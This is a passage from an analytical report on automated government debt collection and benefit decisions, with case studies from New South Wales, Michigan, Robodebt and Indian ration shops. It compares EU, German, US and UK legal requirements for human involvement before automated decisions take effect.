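This officer was in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, since no order went out without the officer's approval. The Ombudsman asked two barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, whether that was enough under the law. Their October 2020 opinion, reprinted in Annexure A, is based on two requirements in the state's Fines Act. The head of the agency, or a public servant with authority to act in that role, must be "satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against the person. That official then "may" make an order, which leaves a choice, at least between a garnishee order,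 seizure of property and a charge on land.

Both requirements need a person to think. Emmett and Pulsford could not identify any human decision-maker in the original system. They concluded that the process was unlawful because no authorised person had reached a state of satisfaction or made a choice.

The barristers thought the manual step fixed part of this problem, because an authorised person now made the orders. They still had doubts, because they saw nothing to show that the officer actually formed the required satisfaction, or that the report gave the officer grounds for it. One check, for example, was labelled "Period for Issue after EN" and had a figure of 21 days. The Act sets a 21-day period, which runs from the agency's direction to impose licence or registration sanctions. The barristers could not tell whether the label referred to that period, or whether the officer knew what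 it meant.

Emmett and Pulsford accepted that an officer could decide many cases at once without reading every file, if the officer had considered what kind of information the files contained and had reasonably concluded that it would make no difference. But the officer could not lawfully approve orders just because the lights were green, or authorise in advance whatever orders the program might later select. On that reading of this Act, a manager's standing order like the one in Marta's agency would not count as authorisation. They added that the fault might have little legal effect for the people on these lists, because the Act more or less required some kind of enforcement against them.

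The agency then rewrote the report. By March 2022 it explained what each light meant and made the officer tick a box to confirm, among other things, that he or she was satisfied as the Act required. In May 2023 Emmett, now working with a different colleague, still thought the process did not meet the Act's requirements. That August the state's Solicitor General advised the agency that it did. The Solicitor General set no limit on how many orders an officer could approve at once, but conceded that a court might find it artificial to say that a person can reason about thousands of debtors together.

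The Ombudsman preferred the Solicitor General's view, partly because an agency can reasonably rely on it, and reached three conclusions in April 2024:

- From January 2016 to March 2019, the use of the system was contrary to law.
- From March 2019 to March 2022, it was "wrong", because officers had no clear and complete basis for their decisions and the system did not properly record them. The Ombudsman had no direct evidence that officers were approving lists without thinking, and so did not find that they had acted unlawfully.
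- From March 2022, there was no adverse finding.

The NSW Government announced that the agency would carry out all of the Ombudsman's recommendations. No court had ruled on the legal question, so the remedy is based on one of two competing legal opinions.

Whatever its legal merits, the approval step probably protected few people. Officers in 2022 knew more than those in 2019 about what the lights meant, but not much more about the people on the list. An order was usually cruel because of the person's bank balance, and the agency often didn't know which bank the person used. An officer approving orders in 2016 would have seen an unpaid fine and a full set of green lights, and would have sent the order that emptied the account. Some banks also made mistakes after the approval, taking money from a customer who had the same name as the debtor.

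Two automatic rules seem to have done much more to reduce complaints. The Ombudsman had suggested by mid-2014 that orders leave a minimum sum in the account, and in August 2016 the agency began telling banks to leave 447.70 dollars. Requests for refunds fell from 1,963 in 2015–16 to 870 in 2016–17, and complaints fell from 214 to 118. The minimum sum worked because the banks, which could see the balance, had to apply it. In September 2018 the agency added a machine learning model that predicts who is vulnerable because of, for example, illness, homelessness or acute hardship. The system leaves out anyone whose predicted likelihood of being vulnerable is 35% or more. Complaints were down to 40 in 2018–19, and the approval step existed for only the last few months of that year. The Ombudsman thinks these changes probably explain much of the decline.

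### Fraud findings in Michigan

Much of the debt in Michigan was false, whereas most people in the New South Wales files owed the money. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) from October 2013 to August 2015 to detect fraud, impose penalties and collect the money.

*Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by former claimants, describes how MiDAS handled suspected fraud. The program compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported, and sent a questionnaire when they differed. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they didn't answer in time, the program recorded that they had deliberately committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant denied any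 intent. MiDAS had no way of assessing intent, which a finding of fraud depends on. The program then issued a notice, allowed 30 days for an appeal, demanded repayment with a penalty and, if the money didn't arrive, sent requests to intercept tax refunds. After that, the agency garnished wages.

The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The agency told one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, that she owed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty after she failed to answer a questionnaire in her online account. She was no longer claiming benefits and had stopped reading the agency's letters there. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency sent its questionnaires and notices to her old address. Between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk accepted that she had misreported her earnings but said it was a mistake. She later signed a settlement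 admitting fraud.

These claimants did have time to object. In 2023 a federal appeals court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs lost money months or years after the notices went out (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). Partly for that reason, it held that two agency supervisors were immune from the claim. So Michigan already had a pause between finding and execution, but it was little use to someone who never saw the notice. An official who had to approve each round of collection might have helped more. Letters to Mendyk were coming back as undeliverable from December 2014, and the agency kept collecting for another year and a half.

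The state later rechecked the findings, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fullest count:

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases rechecked | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer first, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

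The fraud cases from this period involved 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone, so the accusation and the penalty were wrong. A higher error rate, 93%, often appears in accounts of MiDAS. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

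The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and those that reached an investigator may have been stronger to begin with. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate for a process with a person in it. An interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain it. Among the reversed cases with some staff involvement, 72% rested on wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. This method made a person who earned 2,600 dollars in January and then lost the job appear to have earned 200 dollars in each of thirteen weeks, including the weeks of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Adding people had not removed the bad rule, and the District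 Court notes that staff could make fraud findings from the same decision trees as the program.

CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended a form of this averaging for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. It had also recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. Under that plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the program, but not to agree with it. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. Such a review might not have stopped many wrong findings.

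The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions after 22 months, but refunds and compensation took much longer. It finished its review in August 2017 and began refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement, announced by the state in October 2022. A court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than eight years after the automatic decisions stopped. About 3,200 people shared the settlement, Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reported. That averages roughly $6,250 each before legal fees.

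### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's federal government made a similar mistake with averages on a much larger scale. Its scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and looked for past overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better information, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment on record, which could be the whole year.

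Suppose a man worked for half the year, earning 13,000 dollars, and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. If the employer's record covered the full year, averaging made it look as if he had earned 500 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, even when he had no work. The law based his benefit on what he earned in each fortnight, which an annual total can't show.

From 2016 an online system matched the data, sent the letters and calculated the debts, and it could raise a debt without an official examining the case. People had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government then recovered the money by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds and hiring private debt collectors. Deanna Amato, who challenged her debt in the Federal Court, learned of it when the government took her tax refund of about 1,700 dollars. The letters had gone to an old address,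 as in Mendyk's case. In November 2019 the government conceded in Amato's case that averaging had not given it a proper basis for the debt, and it stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

In a 2021 class action judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, Justice Bernard Murphy of the same court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, and had collected about 751 million from some 381,000 of them. The government agreed to pay refunds and 112 million dollars in compensation. In September 2025, almost six years after it gave up averaging, it agreed to pay another 475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

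The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. Paul Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman who investigated the garnishee orders, argues in *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* that mistakes in translating law into code will probably remain the most common source of unlawful conduct when agencies automate.

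Requiring an official to approve each recovery would probably not have stopped Robodebt. In the scheme's first phase, before the online system, staff applied averaging by hand, and the debts they raised from averages alone had the same legal defect. An approving official would have seen a recorded debt and correct arithmetic. To refuse, the official would have needed to ask for payslips, or to know that the department's method was unlawful and have the authority to act on that knowledge. A minister or senior manager who took the 2014 advice seriously could have prevented the scheme before any letters went out.

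### Fingerprints at Indian ration shops

In India, failed automated fingerprint checks stopped people from getting grain they were entitled to. Under the National Food Security Act of 2013, eligible households can get subsidised grain every month from a local ration shop. In the second half of the 2010s, states such as Jharkhand began to require a household member to verify their identity there with a fingerprint. The shopkeeper's machine sent the print to be checked against the central database of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Without a match, the shopkeeper generally could not record a normal sale.

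Nobody had reconsidered the household's entitlement to the grain. But a person could collect it only if their Aadhaar number had been linked to the ration card, the shop had electricity and a working connection, and the reader recognised a finger that age or manual labour might have worn smooth. The Indian finance ministry's *Economic Survey 2016–17* cited estimated failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan and 6% in Gujarat. A failure does not necessarily mean a lost ration, since a person can try again or send a relative.

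Better evidence on lost rations comes from a randomised trial by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, who worked with the government of Jharkhand. The state introduced the fingerprint requirement earlier in some areas than in others, in a programme with about 15 million beneficiaries. The requirement was mainly meant to reduce the diversion of grain, but alone it did not do so. It made little difference to the amount the average household received, but households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less. A 2017 household survey in the same state by Jean Drèze and colleagues also found serious exclusion, particularly among widows and elderly people.

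There seems to be no reliable national count of the people shops turned away. In October 2017 the central government told states not to refuse grain because a fingerprint check had failed, and to accept other proof of identity instead. This helped only if the shopkeeper knew about the exception and was willing to use it. Any correction also came too late to feed a family in the month it was refused grain.

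The rule about execution fits this case awkwardly, because a person was ready to hand over the grain while a machine withheld authorisation. Requiring another official's approval would only have added a second check. People at the shop needed someone who could override a refusal. The government had a reason not to trust shopkeepers with that power, since some were diverting grain. But in the trial, the fingerprint check by itself didn't stop the diversion, which makes a refusal without an override hard to defend.

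### Where each failure began

These cases often appear together as examples of automation gone wrong, but they went wrong at different points.

| Case | Was the decision behind it sound? | What went wrong at execution? | What might have prevented most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue NSW | Usually; most people owed the fine | No official authorised the orders until 2019, and orders could empty accounts | A protected minimum balance from the start |
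| MiDAS | Often not; the program inferred intent from silence or a ticked box | Collection continued when notices had not reached people | Evidence of intent before any finding, and a check that the person knew of it |
| Robodebt | No; averaging could not establish the debt | The government collected debts that had no legal basis | Acting on the legal advice before launch |
| Ration shops | Yes; the household was entitled to the grain | The machine refused to release it | An override at the counter |

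Robodebt's calculation was unlawful before the government collected any money. A person at the execution stage could at best have limited the damage, and only by reopening the calculation. In the ration shops, only the execution failed, so even a perfect decision about who deserved grain would not have helped the people the machine rejected. The ration shop failures count against the view that execution is safe to automate because it is drudgery.

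Michigan failed at both stages and is the best argument for a real approval step. The agency's own records already showed that evidence of intent was missing and that letters had been returned. An official with time to look and authority to refuse could have noticed both. In New South Wales, the officer had the authority but could not see the bank balance, and the process did not call for checking individual files.

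## Where does the law require a person before a decision takes effect?

The dispute in New South Wales was about a statute that required an official to be "satisfied" before the agency could take money from a debtor's account. Many laws require a person somewhere in an automated process, but hardly any require one exactly between the decision and its execution. They usually require a person because the effect is serious, the law leaves a choice open, or someone affected objects. An agency can therefore break the rule against automated execution without breaking the law, or follow the rule and still act unlawfully.

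### Serious effects and no real human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), read this right as a prohibition, so such a decision is unlawful even if nobody complains, unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

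Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. None of these conditions refers to a stage. The regulation doesn't define "decision", but according to recital 71 in its explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure". Deducting 300 euros from Marta's June benefit could therefore be a decision in the legal sense, even though it belongs to the execution stage.

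The condition about effects partly distinguishes between the stages. A data match that nobody acts on doesn't affect Marta, so Article 22 lets the agency automate it. The agency may also automate the deduction once an official has looked into her case and decided that she must repay the money from her next payment, because that decision isn't based solely on automated processing. The agency has a problem under Article 22 when Marta loses money and no person has really judged her case.

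Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, adding a token human does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under Baum and Laux's test, an official who signs four hundred deductions a day without opening a file is in the loop, but those deductions would probably still count as solely automated under Article 22. Article 22 therefore sets a higher standard for the quality of human involvement than a bare approval step does, though it is less strict about where that involvement happens.

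The exceptions are wide, especially for governments. Companies can rely on explicit consent or on the decision being necessary for a contract. A public authority can rely on any EU or national law that authorises the automated decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore let Marta's agency find debts and deduct money without an official, as long as the law also included safeguards for her. According to the Court, these must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. None of these rights requires the agency to delay the deduction while Marta exercises them.

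### A score that counts as a decision

The 2023 judgment is better known for answering a different question, which is who makes the decision when a person acts on a machine's output. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to its business partners. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

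Formally, this arrangement followed the rule about execution, since a machine reached a conclusion and somebody else acted on it. The Court still held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the extra information that people can demand about automated decisions. The lender might owe it to her but generally wouldn't have it. An organisation could also get round Article 22 by splitting a process in two and calling the automated part preparation.

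After this judgment, the legal status of a machine's output can depend on what people later do with it. The same score is a decision if lenders nearly always follow it, and perhaps only preparation for one if they treat it as one item among several, so nobody can tell which it is by inspecting the software. Røhl's scale also classifies a system by what officials do in practice.

The Court set no threshold for heavy reliance, and we can't derive one from how often people agree with the machine. Suppose officials accept 98 of every 100 debts that the program at Marta's agency proposes. They may have investigated every case and found the program right 98 times, or they may have investigated none. The program has effectively decided only if they investigated none, but the acceptance rate is the same either way.

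It is uncertain how far the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment applies within a single agency. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and the gap in legal protection arose because one had the information and the other refused the loan. An agency that both runs the program and employs the official is responsible for the whole process, so a court would more naturally examine whether the official was really involved. The judgment seems to fit better where one authority passes conclusions to another, as when other agencies use the Dutch tax authority's income figures in their means tests.

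The judgment is awkward for defenders of the rule about execution. The rule treats a finding as fairly safe to automate because it has no effect until somebody acts on it. OQ's score also had no effect by itself, but the lender's reliance on it made it decisive. The judgment therefore gives some legal support to the view that control over the decision stage matters more than control over execution. It also fits a demanding version of the rule, in which the person who authorises execution has to do more than follow the machine.

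### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several member states also wanted to keep the prohibition, and the compromise in an April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept it.

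The remaining change was a clarification about contracts. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. An online lender would gain much more from this than a benefits agency, which acts under legislation and has no contract with its claimants.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has adopted a position too, and it had not done so by 25 October, when Rijo (2026) reported the agreement in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording in December 2026.

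### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

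High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such benefits. Marta's agency is reclaiming benefits, but the Act covers its program only if the program counts as AI, which depends on whether it can infer outputs from data. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that subtracts one wage figure from another could easily fall outside the Act, and so could Robodebt's averaging, although the harm would be the same.

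A person on the loop can satisfy Article 14, because a deduction can go ahead without the overseer's approval as long as the overseer is able to stop it. A stricter provision covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. The organisation using one may not take any "action or decision" based on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and those are probably the fields where governments most want to use such systems.

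These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, came into force six days earlier. It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for public benefits. Systems built into regulated products have until 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply, so some agencies could go years longer without an Article 14 duty.

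Most of the Act's bans on particular uses of AI have applied since February 2025. Two more, against systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. One provision already in force requires a person to be involved when police use live facial recognition in public places. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

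### Choices and appeals in Germany

German administrative law requires an official where the law leaves a choice. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Lexmea edition) allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An administrative act is a ruling on an individual case with direct legal effect outside the authority, such as a permit or a demand for payment.

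An authority has discretion when it may choose between lawful outcomes, usually because the statute says it "may" act. It has a margin of judgement when it applies a vague term, such as "suitability" for the civil service, and the courts largely accept its assessment.

Working out what Marta should have received involves neither discretion nor room for judgment, so a legislature could let a program do the sum and send her the demand. But if the law says the agency "may" spread the repayment over several months, section 35a requires a person to make that choice. This is close to Loi and Spielkamp's distinction between concluding that a debt exists and choosing to take the money, except that the German rule depends on the statute's wording at either stage. Changing "may" to "must" would allow the agency to remove the official altogether, while the agency would need an official at the decision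 stage if parliament gave it discretion over which earnings to count.

An administrative act takes legal effect when the authority notifies the person. So when a program issues Marta a payment demand, it changes her legal position, and that change is part of execution. Section 35a permits this in cases that involve no choice, so it isn't a ban on automated execution.

Taxes and social benefits have their own, looser provisions. The Fiscal Code and the Social Code allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The Social Code also obliges an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automated process would not have found. Marta's late wages are such a fact, so if she reports them, the agency can't defend its finding by pointing out that neither database showed them.

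Enforcement has a separate statute. Under section 6 of the federal Administrative Enforcement Act, an authority may enforce an order to do, tolerate or stop something only in one of these situations:

- the order is unappealable
- an appeal does not suspend it
- the authority has ordered immediate enforcement

People generally have a month to object, and if they don't, the order can no longer be appealed. An objection made in time normally suspends the order until the authority has reconsidered it and, if the person sues, until a court has dealt with the case. Demands for money come under another section, with a due date and a waiting period of at least a week, but an objection normally suspends those too.

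Software could check most of these conditions. A program can count the days, search the file for an objection and start enforcement if it finds none. The German rule guarantees a pause in which somebody can object, and an official has to reconsider the case only if somebody does.

The pause also has exceptions. Objections don't suspend demands for taxes and other public charges. They generally don't suspend cuts to basic income support for jobseekers either, even though its recipients are among the people least able to wait for a refund.

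German law comes closest to the rule about execution when an authority wants to enforce an order that would otherwise be suspended. The authority can order immediate enforcement in the individual case, but it normally has to explain in writing why the public interest requires this. The explanation has to go beyond the reasons for the original decision and show why the authority should carry it out now. The person affected can ask a court to restore the suspension.

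### Hearings in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court decided that this rule covers welfare payments, and that a state must offer a hearing before it stops them.

New York's procedure already involved several people. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible discussed this with the recipient, then made a recommendation to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got seven days' notice and could ask in writing for a higher official to review the case. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped. This was generous for an approval step, since at least two officials had agreed before anyone lost money.

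The Court still found it inadequate. Recipients had no chance to present their case in person or question the witnesses against them before the payments stopped, and many could not write well enough to make their case in writing. The Court also required an impartial decision-maker, who could have had some earlier involvement in the case but must not have taken part in the determination under review. An official who approves the agency's own finding without hearing from Marta would not meet this standard, even after reading the file carefully.

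Six years later, the Court limited the right to a prior hearing. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped after a review of his medical condition. He had been able to answer the agency's tentative finding in writing, but he could get an oral hearing only afterwards. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
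- the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court expected that losing them would usually cause less hardship than losing welfare. It thought written medical reports were a more reliable basis for a decision than the disputed facts in welfare cases. It also noted that Eldridge could get full back payment if he won later, although a final decision typically took more than a year. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

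The Court offered no formula, but a simple calculation shows how the factors interact. Let *p* be the chance of a wrongful loss without a prior hearing, *q* the chance with one, *L* the harm that a wrongful loss does before the refund arrives, and *C* the cost of a hearing. A hearing is then worth holding if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a wrongful deduction does $500 of harm, a hearing costs $150, and hearings for everybody would reduce wrongful deductions from 10% to 4%. Each hearing prevents 0.06 × 500 = $30 of harm, which is far less than it costs. Now suppose only people who object get a hearing. Half of them are right, and hearings reduce wrongful deductions in this group to 10%. Each hearing now prevents 0.4 × 500 = $200 of harm, which is more than it costs. This is a good reason to hold hearings on request, but only if people with good objections know they can ask for one.

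The balance also depends on how often the program is wrong. In Michigan, where the state later reversed most of the computer's fraud findings, the risk of error would have been a strong reason for more protection before collection.

### Garnishing wages for a federal debt

A federal agency can collect an overdue non-tax debt by ordering the debtor's employer to withhold part of their wages. It doesn't need a court order. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service describes how the Treasury does this for other agencies in *Administrative Wage Garnishment Background*.

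Imagine an American worker who owes a federal agency 300 dollars and has disposable pay of 500 dollars a week, which is roughly what remains after compulsory deductions and health insurance. The process has four main steps:

1. At least 30 days before starting garnishment proceedings, the agency must send a notice to the worker's last known address. It states the debt, the planned deductions and the worker's rights.
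2. If the worker asks for a hearing within 15 business days of the date on the notice, the hearing must take place before any order goes to the employer. A later request still leads to a hearing, but the order may go out first.
3. A hearing official decides whether to hold the hearing orally or in writing. The worker can dispute the debt, its amount or the repayment terms.
4. If the garnishment goes ahead, the employer withholds up to 15% of disposable pay. In this case that is 75 dollars a week, so it takes four weeks to recover the 300 dollars, leaving aside interest and fees.

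A person who claims hardship must send a financial statement with supporting documents, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Administrative Wage Garnishment Background for Individuals*. The agency may not garnish the wages of anyone who lost their last job involuntarily and has held their current job for less than 12 months.

The hearing and the cap protect the worker at different stages. The hearing can reopen the terms of repayment and also the finding that a debt exists, which belongs to the decision stage. The cap limits the damage at execution even if that finding is wrong. Like Revenue NSW's protected minimum balance, the cap doesn't need an official to apply it, because the employer can see the worker's pay and calculate 15% of it.

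If the worker doesn't reply, no hearing official looks at the case. The Treasury's regulations don't require a person to sign each order either. An order must carry the signature of the agency head or a delegate, but an "image of the signature" is enough, and a computer can print one. American law therefore permits automated execution here once the notice period has passed without a reply.

That makes the notice crucial. Kristen Mendyk, in Michigan, had moved, so sending it to her last known address would not have helped her. The 15% cap would have protected some of her wages, but it doesn't cover tax refunds, which the government can seize under separate rules.

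### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't define how much time, information or authority a person needs for their involvement to be meaningful. Ministers can make regulations, with parliament's approval, that specify which cases count as meaningful involvement.

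The UK's test for real human involvement resembles the EU's. In the EU, however, a significant decision without such involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies, while in the UK it is generally lawful if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

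Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. An organisation may use such data in a solely automated significant decision only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An agency that automated disability benefit assessments would have to meet one of these conditions. Marta's wage records would not normally count as sensitive data, so in the UK her agency could deduct the 300 euros automatically and leave her to challenge it afterwards.

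The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the organisation is making a decision, from human *intervention*, which is a review of a decision a machine has already made. Neither may be a token gesture. On this reading, reviewers should assess the result of a reconsideration before the organisation applies it. This puts a human check before the second decision takes effect, but not before the first does.

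The ICO published this guidance in draft on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) said the final version was expected in summer 2026. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

The Act has different tests for the police and the intelligence services. For law enforcement, only decisions with *adverse* effects count as significant, so a program may decide in somebody's favour without triggering the safeguards. Similarly, in Canada's visa system, software can approve some applicants' eligibility, but only an officer can refuse them. The police may also withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful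 human involvement. They must do this even if the person affected does not know there is anything to challenge.

For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This is a much lower standard than meaningful involvement. The officer in New South Wales who approved whole lists of garnishee orders had an opportunity to reject them, but it is far more doubtful that the officer was meaningfully involved in each decision.

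### Where each system puts the person

In the table, "on request" means that an official has to consider the case only if the person affected asks for it.

| Jurisdiction and rule | What triggers the human requirement | Stage at which the person acts | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects and no real human involvement | Either stage, before the effect; a score can itself be the decision if others rely on it heavily | Contract, explicit consent, or a law with safeguards; human intervention is then on request and can come after the effect |
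| EU: AI Act Article 14, from 2 December 2027 for benefit systems | Use of a high-risk AI system | Oversight during use; approval by two people before any action on a remote biometric match | Programs that don't count as AI; lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum |
| Germany: section 35a | Discretion, a margin of judgement, or no legal provision that permits automation | When the authority issues the act, whose notification gives it legal effect | Looser provisions for taxes and social benefits |
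| Germany: enforcement | An objection, or an order for immediate enforcement | Before enforcement | Taxes, public charges and most cuts to basic income support, where an objection doesn't suspend the decision |
| US: due process | Loss of a protected interest, weighed by the three *Mathews* factors | Before the loss for welfare; sometimes only afterwards for other benefits | Cases in which the existing procedure is reliable enough and a later remedy will do |
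| US: federal wage garnishment | A request for a hearing within 15 business days | Before the order goes to the employer; the hearing can reopen the finding | No request, or a late one, in which case the order may go out first |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request, usually after the decision | Stricter conditions for sensitive data; separate tests for police and intelligence services |

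## Does an official who must approve execution control the outcome?

An approval step protects Marta only if the official refuses approval in the right cases. The rule against automated execution rests on the assumption that officials can do this, as do the EU and UK laws that require real human involvement. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1990s, first with flight simulators and later with risk scores and AI systems. On the whole, officials stop fewer errors than they would need to for the rule to work, although a few studies suggest what would help.

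### What governments expect of the official

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that an agency makes "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's recommendations. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

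Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful", but together they suggest that overseers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. American judges have long been free to disagree with risk scores, but doing so has often made outcomes worse. Explanations of an algorithm's output generally don't help people use it better, and they can make people trust wrong output more.

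Even people who try to consider everything tend to focus on what the algorithm highlights. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk than they otherwise would have. Similarly, an official who sees a 600-euro mismatch in Marta's wages will probably think about the mismatch and not about when her employer paid her.

Green's second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had worries about the accuracy of a risk score called COMPAS, but it let judges consult the score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to consult a score that may never change a sentence,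 and if it may change one, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries.

Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can look up the answer when the judge decides, and statistical models often predict better than people do. Marta's debt depends on something that has already happened. An official can ask her employer when she did the work, so in principle the official can do better than the program. The evidence on predictions may therefore understate how well officials can check benefit debts, but only when they have time to ask.

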